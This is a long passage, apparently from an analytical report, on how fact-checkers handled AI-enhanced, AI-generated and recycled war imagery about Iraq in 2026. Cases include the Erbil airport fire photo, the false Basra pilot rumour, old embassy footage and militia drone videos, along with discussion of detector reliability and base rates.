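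The correction is also difficult to word. BOOM's headline called its images "Falsely Linked" to the war, but if its Erbil picture was the altered photograph, the link to the war was accurate. Alphonso told readers that the base had faced multiple drone and missile strikes, but someone who saw only the headline would have missed that. AAP concluded that the content it had checked was either AI-generated or old and unrelated, which left out the possibility of an altered photograph of a real attack.

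A resident who had heard the explosions and then read that the picture was fake had some reason to distrust the fact-checker. To be accurate, a fact-checker has to say that the attack happened and the smoke was real, but the fire was much smaller than the picture shows. That is less memorable than "this never happened". It also leads readers to ask how much damage there really was, which they couldn't learn from the first reports from Erbil. The KRG's ban on sharing attack footage makes correction harder because it discourages residents from posting genuine pictures for comparison.

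Unlike an invented scene, an altered photograph can be exposed by finding the original. A fact-checker can then show the two pictures together, and readers can see the difference without having to trust any software. AFP's original is therefore stronger evidence than all the detector results in the case.

### What a SynthID mark can prove

The SynthID mark on the Erbil picture doesn't show how much of it the AI tool changed. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini users, explains that a detected mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. Alphonso therefore overstated the evidence by writing that Gemini had "confirmed that the image was created using its tools". The watermark supports only the BBC's finding, as Sohail summarized it, that Google's AI had created or altered the picture.

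Google's dedicated detector can mark which tiles of an image contain the watermark, as Sharon (2026) shows in *Fact Check*, an article on a fake picture of a destroyed Israeli airport. This could help if someone had pasted an AI-generated fire into an otherwise untouched photograph. It would help less if a tool had redrawn the whole frame, because the watermark could then appear all over the picture, including the parts that the tool had copied faithfully.

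Gemini's check for Google's watermark was little more than three months old when the Erbil picture appeared. Google added it on 20 November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Gemini can also mix up the results for different files in one conversation, according to Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026), so starting a new chat for each file is a sensible precaution. The problem is unlikely to have affected the Erbil case as a whole, since three other teams also found the watermark, but it is a reason not to rely on one reply from Gemini.

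A negative result proves very little. Another company's tool may have made the picture, and MSPoweruser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content still have a minor* reported that minor changes made with Google's own photo editor could escape detection. Someone may also have removed the evidence, which is why OpenAI designed its own checking tool to avoid a definite verdict when it finds no signal, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

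The dedicated detector, now open to everyone, also covers files from partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. A positive result therefore doesn't always mean that a file came from Google's tools. When Google extended its checks to Chrome and Search, it focused mainly on images at first, and verification for video and audio was still in development, ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search* reported. That is a serious limitation for Iraq, where much of the suspected fake material is video.

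### What an 88.4% score means

Hive's score for the Erbil picture does not mean that 88.4% of the picture was artificial. Another detector might have given a different figure, just as two detectors scored Sharon's fake airport picture at 74% and 99.9%.

Enhanced photographs are especially hard for such tools to classify, because a classifier trained to sort files into "real" and "AI-generated" has no good category for a real scene with an invented fire. Alphonso's other picture, of a mass funeral in Iran, scored 100%. The lower score for the Erbil picture could reflect the real photograph underneath, but it could just as well reflect something like file compression, so the score can't be used to tell an enhanced picture from a generated one.

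How far to trust a detector also depends on how common fakes are among the pictures it checks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Someone runs it on two collections of 1,000 images, one with 300 fakes and the other with 30.

| Expected result | 300 fakes in 1,000 | 30 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that the tool flags | 270 | 27 |
| Real images that it flags | 35 | about 49 |
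| Flagged images that are fake | about 89% | about 36% |
| Fakes that it misses | 30 | 3 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so many more real images that a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than there are fakes. If p is the share of fakes in the collection, the chance that a flagged image is fake is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). This chance is one half when p is about 5%, so below that level a flag is more likely to be wrong than right.

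A second detector with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 91% of the images that both tools flagged would then be fake, even in the collection with only 30 fakes. But detectors trained on similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A watermark or an original photograph is a better second piece of evidence because it doesn't depend on the same kind of estimate.

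A flag is therefore also more useful to a fact-checker than to an ordinary user. Fact-checkers mostly test pictures that already look suspicious, so their collections probably resemble the first column. If a resident of Erbil tested every war picture in a feed, those pictures might be closer to the second column, and the resident would then wrongly dismiss many genuine photographs.

Nobody knows what share of the war footage on Iraqi social media was fake in March, and a detector alone couldn't measure it. In the second collection, it would flag about 76 images, two and a half times the 30 that were fake. A researcher who wanted to measure the flood that Shafaq News described would first have to check a sample by hand to find out how often the detector was wrong on Iraqi footage.

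## The rumoured American jet and captured pilots in Basra

On 5 March 2026, four days after the fire at Erbil airport, a rumour spread online that an American fighter jet had come down near Basra, the largest city in southern Iraq, and that Iraqi forces had captured its two pilots. There was almost certainly no crash, whereas the Erbil picture had exaggerated a real fire. A detailed account of the supposed crash circulated anyway, along with a video of a man under a parachute and AI-generated pictures of the supposed capture. Nobody has publicly traced any of this material to its maker.

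### A report with a time and a place

Kurdistan24's *US Central Command Rejects Reports of American Fighter Jet Shot Down* has the fullest version of the written report, which it credits to security sources in Basra. The sources said a jet had crashed at 10 p.m. in the Karma area of Abu Sukhayr district, behind Basra International Airport. They said the National Security service, working with airport security and the Facilities Protection Service, which guards government buildings, had then captured two American pilots and moved them to a secure location for questioning.

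The report is written in the style of a police log. The agencies it mentions are ones a reader would expect near an airport, and two captives would fit an F-15E, which carries a crew of two. But it gives no aircraft type, no names and no description of the wreck. An outsider could have disproved it only by visiting a field behind the airport at night.

The night of the rumoured events is uncertain. Most outlets place them on Thursday 5 March, but Al Bawaba's *U.S. fighter jet shot down over Basra, Iraq* (2026), which stated the shoot-down as fact, is time-stamped 08:43 GMT that day, late morning in Basra. If the stamp is right, the sources meant Wednesday night. If it's an evening time with the "p.m." missing, the article went up less than two hours after the supposed crash.

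### The police go looking

The first public step by an Iraqi authority strengthened the rumour. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV, citing Al Jazeera Arabic, reported that the Basra Police Command had sent teams on Thursday to find an American pilot. The police said an aircraft had crashed in the province. Egypt Independent's *US aircraft crashes in Iraq; search underway for missing pilot* dates their announcement to late Thursday.

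The police search probably helped spread the rumour more than any picture did. An editor who wouldn't publish an anonymous tip about captured Americans could still report that police were searching for an American. The search shows only that the police had heard something and took it seriously, and they may have heard the same tip.

The police search seemed to confirm the report but also contradicted it, since the police were still looking for a pilot while the security sources said two were in custody. Other outlets published their own versions. *News of an American aircraft downed in Basra*, on the Yemeni news site Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni, credited Iran with downing the aircraft. Niles's *Iraqis Put $1 Million Bounty on Head of U.S. Pilot*, on the aviation site AvBrief, described a manhunt.

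| Account | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| Security sources, in Kurdistan24 | Shot down near the airport | Two Americans in custody |
| Basra police, in Samaa TV | Crashed, cause unclear | One pilot missing |
| Al Bawaba | Shot down, according to Iraqi sources | One pilot missing, capture unconfirmed |
| Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni | Shot down by Iran | One pilot in custody, according to Iraqi platforms |
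| Niles | Reportedly down, type not named | One pilot on the run |

Niles relayed reports that Ashab al-Kahf had offered a million dollars for the pilot's head and that hundreds of people, including militiamen, had joined the hunt. Niles names no source and mistakenly calls Ashab al-Kahf, a militia, a tribe, so the bounty may itself be a rumour. A smaller offer is better documented. Shafaq News' *IRI offers $100K+ bounty for information on US personnel* (2026) reports that on 13 March the Islamic Resistance in Iraq promised 150 million dinars, about $114,000, for information leading to the "capture or neutralization" of senior American military or intelligence officials. With such rewards on offer, a false report of a pilot on the run could have led someone to kill a stranger mistaken for him.

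During the American invasion in 2003, hundreds of Iraqi police and security agents searched the Tigris in Baghdad for a rumoured downed airman, shooting into the reeds and setting fire to the brush, the Associated Press reported. The Pentagon had no reports of a missing pilot. The search began after witnesses said they had seen parachutes, and hundreds of onlookers tried to join in, according to BreakingNews.ie. Making a convincing picture of a pilot who didn't exist would have been difficult in 2003, but by 2026 anyone with an image generator could do it in about a minute.

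### The parachute clip

Samant (2026) reported in *Did A US Jet Really Go Down In Basrah?* that the clip had more than 32,000 views, far fewer than the millions that the war's best-known fakes drew. The Yemeni site described a parachute opening in the air while a resident comments on the scene. Neither account identifies who filmed the clip or explains how anyone knew it was filmed in Basra.

Checking the light in the video would have been an easy first step. By 10 p.m. in early March, Basra has been dark for about four hours, so a parachute filmed against a bright sky could not have come from the crash that the security sources described. Geolocating the video would have been much harder with only empty sky in the background.

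The clip may have been genuine footage of something else. Six American airmen had ejected over Kuwait three days earlier, and someone could have recaptioned film of their descent. The clip could also have been older footage. In April, users shared a video that they said showed Iranian forces capturing an American pilot, but a reverse image search traced it to a Libyan soldier's parachute jump, according to The Express Tribune's *Viral video does not show Iranian soldiers capturing US pilot* (2026). No comparable check of the Basra clip is known, so both explanations are guesses.

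### The pictures of the captive

Samant also reported that users had shared AI-generated pictures, believing that Iraqi forces had captured a pilot, but did not explain who had identified the pictures as AI-generated or how. The "widely circulated image" in Shafaq News' article of 23 March may well be one of them. Shafaq News called the claim false but did not say how the image was made. The claim that the Basra pictures are AI-generated therefore depends on a single sentence in Samant's article.

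There is much better evidence that similar pictures set in Iran were AI-generated. By 9 March, users were sharing three images of supposed Delta Force soldiers in captivity, some kneeling near a portrait of Khamenei. Full Fact's *Viral images of ‘US soldiers captured in Iran’ are AI-generated* reported both visible and invisible Google watermarks. Another fake appeared on 5 April in an Arabic post claiming that the Revolutionary Guard was holding a female American pilot. *FAKE Image Shows 'Captured' American In Iran Wearing Authentic U.S. Military Uniform* (Payne, 2026) found a SynthID mark in it.

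Iran shot down an F-15E on 3 April, and American forces rescued the second of its two crew members early on the day the April picture appeared. Because a fake picture of a captive can accompany a real shoot-down, proving the Basra pictures fake would not have proved that no jet had crashed.

The report, clip and pictures were each weak evidence alone, but each supplied something the others lacked. The security sources' account gave viewers a place and time to attach to the clip, and the clip seemed to add an eyewitness to the account. The pictures appeared to show the capture itself, which Iraqi forces would hardly have let a passer-by film. Someone who noticed that a picture looked artificial could still point to the police search, and anyone who doubted the anonymous sources still had the video to consider.

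### Why Iraqis had reason to believe it

Three American jets did go down that week in Kuwait, which borders Basra province. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the F-15Es at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March, just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew survived. Iran's military command added to the confusion by claiming that it had downed an F-15 near the Kuwaiti-Iraqi border.

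The Revolutionary Guard then claimed to have shot down another F-15E. Iran's Fars news agency, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *CENTCOM denies Iran's claim it shot down F-15E Strike Eagle* (2026), placed it "on the edge of the country's southwestern borders", just across from Basra. The Week's *Was a US F-15E jet shot down over Iran?* (2026) cited Turkish media reports that the crew had ejected safely and that Israeli and American forces had then rescued them. Basra residents who heard on Thursday that a jet had crashed behind the airport might reasonably have assumed it was the same aircraft.

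Al Bawaba gave the Basra story more weight by linking it to earlier ones, writing that the jet, if verified, would be the fifth American loss of the war. Only three of the four earlier losses it counted had happened. The fourth was apparently the unverified shoot-down that the Revolutionary Guard had claimed.

Another picture shows an American pilot kneeling in Kuwait, facing a Kuwaiti man who, according to the caption, had picked up a metal pipe because he took the pilot for an Iranian. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick found a SynthID watermark in the file, but they also found an earlier, blurry version on Telegram that matched it exactly. Their AFP story, as published by The Standard in Hong Kong, said that a video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March and that satellite images confirmed the location. The sharp picture was an AI enhancement of what seems to have been a real encounter.

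The fact-checking site Snopes called the same picture fake. *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, by Christensen, acknowledged that someone might have enhanced a genuine photograph, but Snopes counts such images as fake whatever they are based on. Christensen had not yet been able to verify the blurry version or the video. The Snopes rule is sensible for deciding whether to trust details such as a pilot's face or fingers. But American pilots had in fact come down nearby, and the rule does not help a reader in Basra find that out.

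There is no evidence that the people who made the Basra pictures used the Kuwaiti one. But millions of people had seen it by then, and a picture of another captive pilot three days later would have looked like another incident of the same kind.

On the same Thursday, Lieutenant General Qais al-Mohammadawi, deputy head of Iraq's Joint Operations Command, accused US forces of landing in the Najaf desert without permission, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq says US airborne deployment in Najaf was ‘uncoordinated’* (2026). The New Region reported that fire from the air had killed an Iraqi soldier whose unit went to investigate. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had run a secret outpost in Iraq's western desert. Iraq's Security Media Cell responded that the incident in the American coverage dated from 5 March, according to Rudaw's *Iraq denies new unauthorized landings after alleged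 Israeli base report*. The story about the jet and pilots in Basra was false, but al-Mohammadawi seems to have been right that foreign troops had landed, though he may have named the wrong country.

### The denials

CENTCOM said on X on 5 March that the rumours of a jet shot down over Basra were "baseless and NOT TRUE". A US official told Al Jazeera the same thing.

Some readers noted that the post ruled out only a shoot-down, while the Basra police had spoken of a crash. Niles reported that US officials had declined to comment on a possible accident or mechanical failure. Samant wrote that CENTCOM had first said the jet "didn't crash" and later changed this to "wasn't shot down". The post that Kurdistan24 and Samaa TV reproduced contains only the second denial, and Samant doesn't give the text of an earlier post. One reader of Niles's article argued that commanders would keep quiet or deny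 everything to protect a pilot in hostile territory, which would mean that no American statement could count against the rumour.

Better evidence came on 13 March, when Kim and Schreck (2026), in *A US military refueling plane crashed in Iraq, killing 6*, counted four aircraft that the US had publicly acknowledged losing in crashes. The three jets in Kuwait and the refuelling plane account for all four. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) described the F-15E lost in April as the first American aircraft brought down by Iranian fire. These counts depend on American openness, but the April loss became public while one of the crew was still missing, when a reader who suspects a cover-up would expect silence. No one has since produced wreckage from Basra, named a prisoner or identified a bereaved family.

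The Iraqi denial is much harder to trace, because no statement from a named Iraqi body has surfaced. The unnamed "authorities" in Shafaq's article may have been CENTCOM, or a local body whose announcement never reached the wider press. The most useful denial would have come from the Basra police, who had started the search and could have announced that they found nothing. If they did announce this, the outlets that reported the search don't appear to have reported it.

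### The tanker that did crash

A week later, an American aircraft did crash in Iraq. CENTCOM's *Loss of U.S. KC-135 Over Iraq* (2026) announced on 12 March that one of two aircraft involved in an incident had gone down in the west of the country and the other had landed safely. It ruled out hostile and friendly fire. The next day, CENTCOM confirmed that all six crew members were dead. Later accounts describe a mid-air collision between two tankers.

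According to Rudaw, the Islamic Resistance in Iraq said it had brought down the plane with "appropriate weapons". Later that day, the group said it had also hit the second tanker and that its crew had escaped to "one of the enemy's airports". The surviving plane landed in Israel, according to the Israeli ambassador in Washington. Apart from the claimed hits, CENTCOM had already announced most of what the group said.

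FDD's Long War Journal's *Iran-backed Iraqi militias claim downing of US aircraft* (2026) gives a physical reason to doubt the claim. KC-135s usually refuel other aircraft at 20,000 to 30,000 feet. The shoulder-fired missiles Iran would most likely give the militias reach 15,000 feet at most, and the militias aren't known to have anything larger. The publisher, a Washington think tank, has long opposed Iran's government, but anyone can check those altitudes. The group that claimed the downing also released no video and named no weapon, although Iraqi militias often film their attacks.

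CENTCOM announced the loss of the tanker the same day, though by its own account enemy fire did not cause the crash. It could have done the same if a fighter had come down near Basra through mechanical failure. The apparent loophole in the phrase "shot down" therefore looks like loose wording.

In mid-March, local sources in Iraq twice claimed that an American aircraft had been shot down, and CENTCOM denied it both times. The first of these disputes to consider involved no aircraft at all, while six people had died in the other. The denials sounded alike, so to tell the cases apart, readers had to check what CENTCOM admitted as well as what it denied.

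### Asking Grok

Samant's article cited "fact-checking by Grok and other sources" to support its verdict on Basra. Grok, X's chatbot, had apparently found no verified news outlet or video evidence confirming a shoot-down. The verdict was right, but citing Grok added very little support for it.

On 7 March, BBC Verify reported that Grok was telling users that AI-generated videos and photos of the war were genuine. Ten days later, Tess McClure reported in The Guardian that Gemini was making the same mistake. The chatbots also misidentified real images. McClure's main example was a real aerial photograph of graves in Minab, the Iranian town where a strike on a girls' school had killed well over a hundred people on the first day of the war. Gemini placed it in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquake, while Grok placed it in a Jakarta cemetery for Covid-19 victims in July 2021. Answers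 like these make it easier for people to deny that the graves exist, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Chatbots probably go wrong here because they convert the picture into numbers that capture its general content, such as rows of fresh graves seen from above, and then write a likely reply one word at a time. Many cemeteries share that content. Captions for such photographs usually give a place and a date, so a likely reply does too, even when the model has no real match. Asking two chatbots would at least have exposed the problem with the Minab photograph, since their answers, Turkey and Indonesia, couldn't both be right. Agreement would have proved much less, as it does between two detectors trained on similar pictures.

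Christensen used a chatbot more safely, asking Gemini whether the Kuwaiti picture had a SynthID watermark, which Google's detector can check from the file alone. No detector can establish whether a jet has crashed in Basra, so a chatbot has to rely on what people have already published, and in the first hours most of that just repeats the rumour.

Grok's reported reasoning would have failed three days earlier, on 2 March. At 7:30 that morning, three American jets had just gone down in Kuwait and CENTCOM had not yet issued its statement, so a chatbot that waited for verified outlets could have told a Kuwaiti watching a parachute that nothing had happened. In the Basra case, Al Bawaba had already reported the shoot-down as fact, so a chatbot that relied on that headline could have wrongly confirmed the shoot-down.

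## Old footage presented as new attacks

Several of the false clips about Iraq that fact-checkers examined in March 2026 were old recordings with new captions. Real footage of an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad was already online, so people could repost it without fabricating anything. They had to fabricate pictures of a captured American pilot in Basra because no such pilot existed.

### The storming of the embassy

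In the second half of March, Facebook users shared a video of a crowd attacking the US embassy in Baghdad. They claimed the attack followed the death of Ali Larijani, a top Iranian security official whom Israel killed in an air strike on 17 March.

Soch Fact Check took still frames from the clip and searched for earlier copies. One match was a video that Israel's public broadcaster had uploaded to YouTube on 31 December 2019, the day protesters broke into the compound after American air strikes on an Iran-backed militia. Another was a Euronews Arabic report from the same day. The clip that users were sharing still had the Euronews watermark in its top left corner, so an attentive viewer could have found the source without any special tool. (A caption under one of Soch's pictures dates the original to March 2017, but that looks like a slip.)

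The search also showed that the Lebanese newspaper An-Nahar had published a fact-check of the same footage on 14 March, three days before Larijani died. The clip was therefore already circulating as a current attack before users linked it to his death.

A drone did hit the embassy the day after the strike on Larijani, which made the false attack easier to believe. Unlike the drone strike, a crowd inside the compound would have meant that Iraqi forces had let people through the Green Zone or failed to stop them.

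Soch Fact Check linked to roughly 50 posts of the clip, most of them on Facebook and Instagram, but gave no view totals.

### Chinooks over Baghdad

The helicopter clip supposedly showed American Chinooks, large twin-rotor transport aircraft, in Baghdad during the war. Misbar rated the claim misleading and dated the video to April 2025.

That date refutes the claim but does not establish where the helicopters were. American troops were also in Iraq in April 2025, so the clip may show Baghdad. If so, only the date was wrong, as with the old video of an American strike in al-Anbar.

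Chinooks mainly carry troops and cargo, so a viewer in March 2026 who believed the footage was new could have thought the helicopters were evacuating the embassy or bringing in soldiers. Less than three weeks earlier, an Iraqi general had accused the United States of landing troops in the Najaf desert. No view count for the clip has surfaced.

### A Yemeni port with an Iraqi caption

Another widely shared clip shows a huge fire on the horizon beyond a road and some buildings. The fire was at Hodeidah, a Yemeni port that Israel bombed on 20 July 2024. From 28 February 2026, users passed the clip off as footage of a burning American air base in Saudi Arabia.

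Most of the captions that fact-checkers quoted credited Iran. But The Quint, an Indian news site, examined a version in which users wrote, "The Iraqi drones participate in striking the American bases in the Gulf." They also added a line that closely follows a Quranic verse about people who wronged themselves. The Quint treated the post as a claim about Iranian drones and did not address the mention of Iraqi ones.

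The caption's claim about Iraq was plausible because militias there were claiming attacks on American forces almost daily, but the footage showed a fire in another country 20 months earlier.

The fact-checker BOOM had identified the port by 1 March, after searching for still frames and then for Arabic keywords, which led to a 2024 report by the Rassd News Network. In *Viral video shows strikes on Yemen, not attack on U.S. airbase*, Weyand (2026) matched the clip to two Arabic news reports from July 2024 and found no legitimate report of a hit on an American air base near Riyadh.

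Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) describes a different method. Fact-checkers matched a roof marked "unicef", panels on the roof next door and patches of greenery in the video to satellite images of a road in a Yemeni port. This method would have worked even if nobody had posted the original video.

One Instagram version, which credited an Iranian missile, had more than 180,000 views, according to Full Fact. Soch Fact Check listed at least as many posts of this clip as of the embassy clip. The Quint didn't name an account or give a view count for the version about Iraqi drones.

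### The crying soldier

A video of an American soldier in tears also carried a false claim about Baghdad, but no original footage existed. Adhikari (2026) examined it on 3 March for the Indian site NewsMeter in *US soldier crying on battlefield, Riyadh US embassy destroyed?* In the video, a person in uniform weeps and says, "I can't see my daughter anymore," while two soldiers sit in the background. An X user captioned it with the claim that American embassies "from Islamabad to Baghdad" were on fire.

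The video shows no embassy, and it was posted 11 days before the missile strike on the embassy in Baghdad. The same user also wrote that Iran was attacking "the US military base in Tehran". The United States has no base in Tehran, so a reader could have dismissed the caption without examining the video.

The evidence that AI made the video is good but less clear-cut than a match with an old broadcast. Adhikari pointed to a rubbery face, fingers that merged into a phone, and lighting that didn't fit the background. Hive, the detector that had scored the Erbil picture at 88.4%, rated the whole video only 33.1% likely to be AI-generated, though it flagged a small portion with 83.3% confidence. Someone who read only Hive's overall score would probably have concluded that the video was real. A second tool, Deepfake-O-Meter, gave much stronger indications of AI.

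A day earlier, in *AI Video Shared As US Soldier Crying After Iran Missile Attack*, Das (2026) checked what may be the same video or a close variant. This soldier also held an oddly shaped phone, but the caption blamed Trump and did not mention embassies. Das found a distorted flag patch on the uniform and ran the sound through Hiya, a voice detector, which gave it 8 out of 100 for authenticity. Checking the voice is useful because a video generator has to get both picture and sound right. Neither Adhikari nor Das gave a view count.

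### Why old footage is easier to disprove

A reverse image search could find the dated original of the embassy clip. There was no original for the crying soldier, so Adhikari had to rely on visual flaws, detector scores and the lack of news reports, each of which a determined believer could dispute.

Readers learn more from a match with an older image than from even a positive test for AI. Summers used the image search engine TinEye to check a picture that supposedly showed the Burj Khalifa on fire, and found that it was a photograph of the tower in fog from more than a decade earlier, which explained everything in the picture. Summers also found a SynthID watermark in an image of Khamenei's body under rubble. The watermark was enough to reject the image but could not show where the body was or what state it was in.

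AI detection tools can't identify recycled footage. The video of the storming of the embassy is real, so a detector that works properly should classify it as genuine. A user who checks only for AI could see that result and trust the false caption more than before.

Old clips also get easier to identify each time they are reused, because a search may bring up an earlier fact-check along with the original, as it did for the embassy. Before footage of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin was presented as an attack on Tel Aviv in 2026, Full Fact had already seen it presented as an attack in Ukraine in 2022 and as one on Tel Aviv in October 2024.

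Once someone has fact-checked an AI video, a search can find that check too, so the video loses some of its advantage. But a forger can generate another video of a crying soldier in a few minutes, with a different face and uniform, and the fact-checker has to start again.

Reverse searches can miss a video that has been cropped or mirrored, or one that previously existed only in a private chat. Geolocation helps in those cases if the frame contains something as distinctive as the "unicef" roof.

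Chatbots can also wrongly identify new footage as old, as Grok did with the graves in Minab. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran quickly became one of the* (2026), a monthly brief from an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, reports that Grok also placed real footage of Minab's devastated school in Pakistan or Afghanistan. A claim that footage is recycled needs an earlier copy as evidence, which Grok could not have had because the footage was new.

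### Iraqi footage passed off as other places

Film of Iraq's wars also circulates as footage of other countries. In June 2025, a TikTok user presented film of the 2003 bombing of Baghdad as a bombardment of Israel, according to EBU Spotlight's *Footage from 2003 Baghdad bombing goes viral with claim it shows Israel* (2025). In March 2026, Full Fact found a clip from the start of the 2003 Iraq war circulating as footage of an attack on American bases in the Gulf.

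People have already reshared footage from the current war as new attacks. On 12 March 2026, ABC News uploaded a video of two oil tankers that had been attacked in Iraqi waters. One person died and 38 were rescued. Users later shared similar footage as an Iranian attack on a tanker in the United Arab Emirates. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian attack on UAE oil tanker is old* lists two posts with 67,000 and 77,000 views, and others with a combined 76,000.

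### How much was recycled and how much was synthetic

Three sets of figures give some idea of the balance between old and AI-generated material. Full Fact counted its own staff's findings about the war, while EDMO surveyed 34 fact-checking organisations, nearly all European. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) uses Google's Gemini to categorise mostly English-language fact-checks from 40 organisations worldwide.

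| Count | What it covers | Old or miscaptioned | Made or altered with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, to 13 March | Posts about the war | At least 15 videos | 8 images |
| EDMO, March | 1,690 fact-checks on all topics, 665 of them on the war | No figure | 338 |
| ImageWhisperer, March | 943 claims on all topics | 208 | 313 |

EDMO counted 665 fact-checks about the war and 338 involving AI on any subject. AI was therefore involved in at most 51% of the war fact-checks, and the true share must be lower because the 338 include AI fakes from Hungary's election campaign. The remaining war fact-checks weren't all about recycled footage, since some false claims have no picture attached.

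The ImageWhisperer data contain 313 items classed as AI and 208 pieces of old media, but the 313 include edited pictures, face swaps and fake screenshots. Only 207 were wholly AI-generated. Another 119 items were media taken out of context, which would bring the total for real footage with a false description to 327. Only six items were classed as AI enhancement, the category that best fits the Erbil fire. Gemini sorted the claims and may have misclassified some, and only 352 of the 943 concerned military conflict.

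All three counts are also biased towards old footage, because it is easier to prove false. Thompson (2026) states in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* that The New York Times' much-quoted count of over 110 items covers only AI-generated material, so it can't show whether old or AI-generated footage was more common.

Old footage probably became less common relative to AI-generated imagery as the war went on. *The War of Screens* (Gutiérrez Cortés) describes a Mexican university's monitoring of the first week, when recycled and misleading material was most common in the opening days. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard had identified 151 false claims about the war by late August and had seen a shift from misrepresented footage to AI-generated imagery. That order makes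 sense, because old footage of an explosion can be posted within minutes of a new strike. Neither source gives percentages.

None of these counts has a figure for Iraq. ImageWhisperer lists 354 claims for the Middle East but doesn't break them down by country, and Shafaq News gave no count of either kind. During the war, footage tied to an Iraqi claim was publicly challenged in about seven cases. Four involved real footage: the embassy, the Chinooks, the port and the jets that Iraqis had supposedly filmed. The other three involved AI: the Erbil fire, the Basra pilot and the crying soldier. Most of the people who checked them work outside Iraq and chose clips that their own readers were sharing, so the four-to-three split is very weak evidence of what Iraqis saw.

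## Genuine attack videos released by Iraqi armed groups

On 23 March 2026, the day Shafaq News reported on fabricated videos of drone strikes on American bases in Iraq, the Islamic Resistance in Iraq published a genuine video of such an attack. Cameras on small drones had recorded strikes on a radar and a helicopter at Victory Base, beside Baghdad's airport. A reader of Shafaq's article could reasonably have taken the video for another fake. Iran-aligned groups released at least two other widely shared drone videos that month, but only the 23 March video has been publicly checked in detail.

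### The attack on the aircraft shelter

The militias filmed Victory Base with first-person-view (FPV) drones. The operator wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera, and steers by it until the drone hits something and explodes. Yehoshua Kalisky, of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told the Israeli news site Ynet that it is "as if he is riding on top of the drone". The explosion destroys the camera, but the operator's equipment has already received the video, so the group can publish the recording. It ends at or just before the impact and therefore can't show the damage.

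Kataib Hezbollah's video was on X by 14 March. In it, a drone flies around inside the base for several minutes and then hits a building, which SOFX's *Iran-Backed Militia Releases Footage of FPV Drone Strike on U.S. Base* (2026) identifies as a hardened aircraft shelter. An analyst on X called the strike the first FPV attack by an Iran-backed militia in Iraq. Ynet was more cautious, writing "if confirmed".

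Naya, a pro-Iranian Iraqi channel, broadcast the footage. Ynet and SOFX both quote a complaint, apparently from Naya's report, that CENTCOM "always claims the attacks are successfully intercepted". The video shows that defenders missed at least one drone. It doesn't indicate how many they stopped, because a militia has little reason to publish recordings of its failures.

### The flight over the embassy

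The next video, which Saraya Awliya al-Dam posted on Telegram, showed a small quadcopter flying over the US embassy compound in daylight but no attack, according to Iran International's *Iraqi group says it flew a drone over US embassy in Baghdad* (2026). The broadcaster said nobody had independently verified the footage.

Iran International published its report at 6:32 a.m. Baghdad time on 17 March, about 20 minutes after sunrise. The militia had posted the video before that, so the flight almost certainly took place on 16 March or earlier.

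That timing matters because drones attacked the embassy in the early hours of 17 March. Later that day, Iran's Press TV shared the video and wrote that the drone had flown "like a free bird" without setting off the air defences, according to New Kerala's *Iranian Media Shares Drone Footage Over US Embassy in Baghdad Amid Attacks*. Air defences had fired at drones over Baghdad that night, so anyone who assumed the video showed that night's attack would have wrongly concluded that the defences had done nothing.

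Accounts of the attack also disagreed. A security source told Shafaq News that Iraqi air defences had shot down all four drones. Reuters' *Drones, rockets attack US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* (2026) reports at least five drones and describes the assault as the most intense so far. A Reuters witness quoted by Nazeh and Rasheed (2026) saw defenders shoot down two drones and saw a third strike inside the compound. CNN geolocated videos of an explosion near the embassy, which confirms the explosion but not how many drones got through.

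The date of the daylight flight needs checking because genuine footage of a drone over the embassy could be years old. In April 2020 an Iraqi group called the League of the Revolutionaries released its own aerial film of the embassy, including the helicopter landing pad. Long War Journal's *League of the Revolutionaries threatens U.S. Embassy in Iraq* (2020) could not establish when the group had filmed it, and noted that an unidentified commercial drone had hovered over the compound the previous May. A post by the Turkish agency Anadolu, which Libnanews (2026) republished, described nearly two minutes of unchallenged flight by what was probably an FPV drone, but it didn't explain how the footage was dated.

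### The radar and the helicopter

Newdick (2026), in *Drone Attack On Parked U.S. Army Black Hawk In Iraq*, gives the most detailed description of the 23 March footage. In one scene, a drone approaches two Black Hawk helicopters parked behind a low blast wall. The picture cuts out just before the drone explodes on or close to one helicopter's main rotor. The other scene shows an attack on a Sentinel, a radar that warns short-range air defences of incoming aircraft and drones. Its antenna is turning, so it was in use. A second drone then films the radar burning.

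A viewer can therefore see that a drone hit the radar, but has to infer that one hit the helicopter. Defence Blog's *FPV drone hits U.S. Black Hawk helicopter in Iraq* nonetheless describes "a direct impact" on the aircraft.

The recording is genuine, but the group that published it also edited the footage to obscure the side panels where Black Hawks that carry the wounded display red crosses. The laws of war protect medical transport that carries the emblem, so the group had an obvious motive for hiding it.

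The picture also stays clear when the drones drop close to the ground and pass behind structures, where a radio signal would normally break up. Viewers could easily mistake this for a sign of AI. Newdick suggests that the operators may have launched from very near the base, or that the drones may have trailed a fibre-optic cable that carried the video back.

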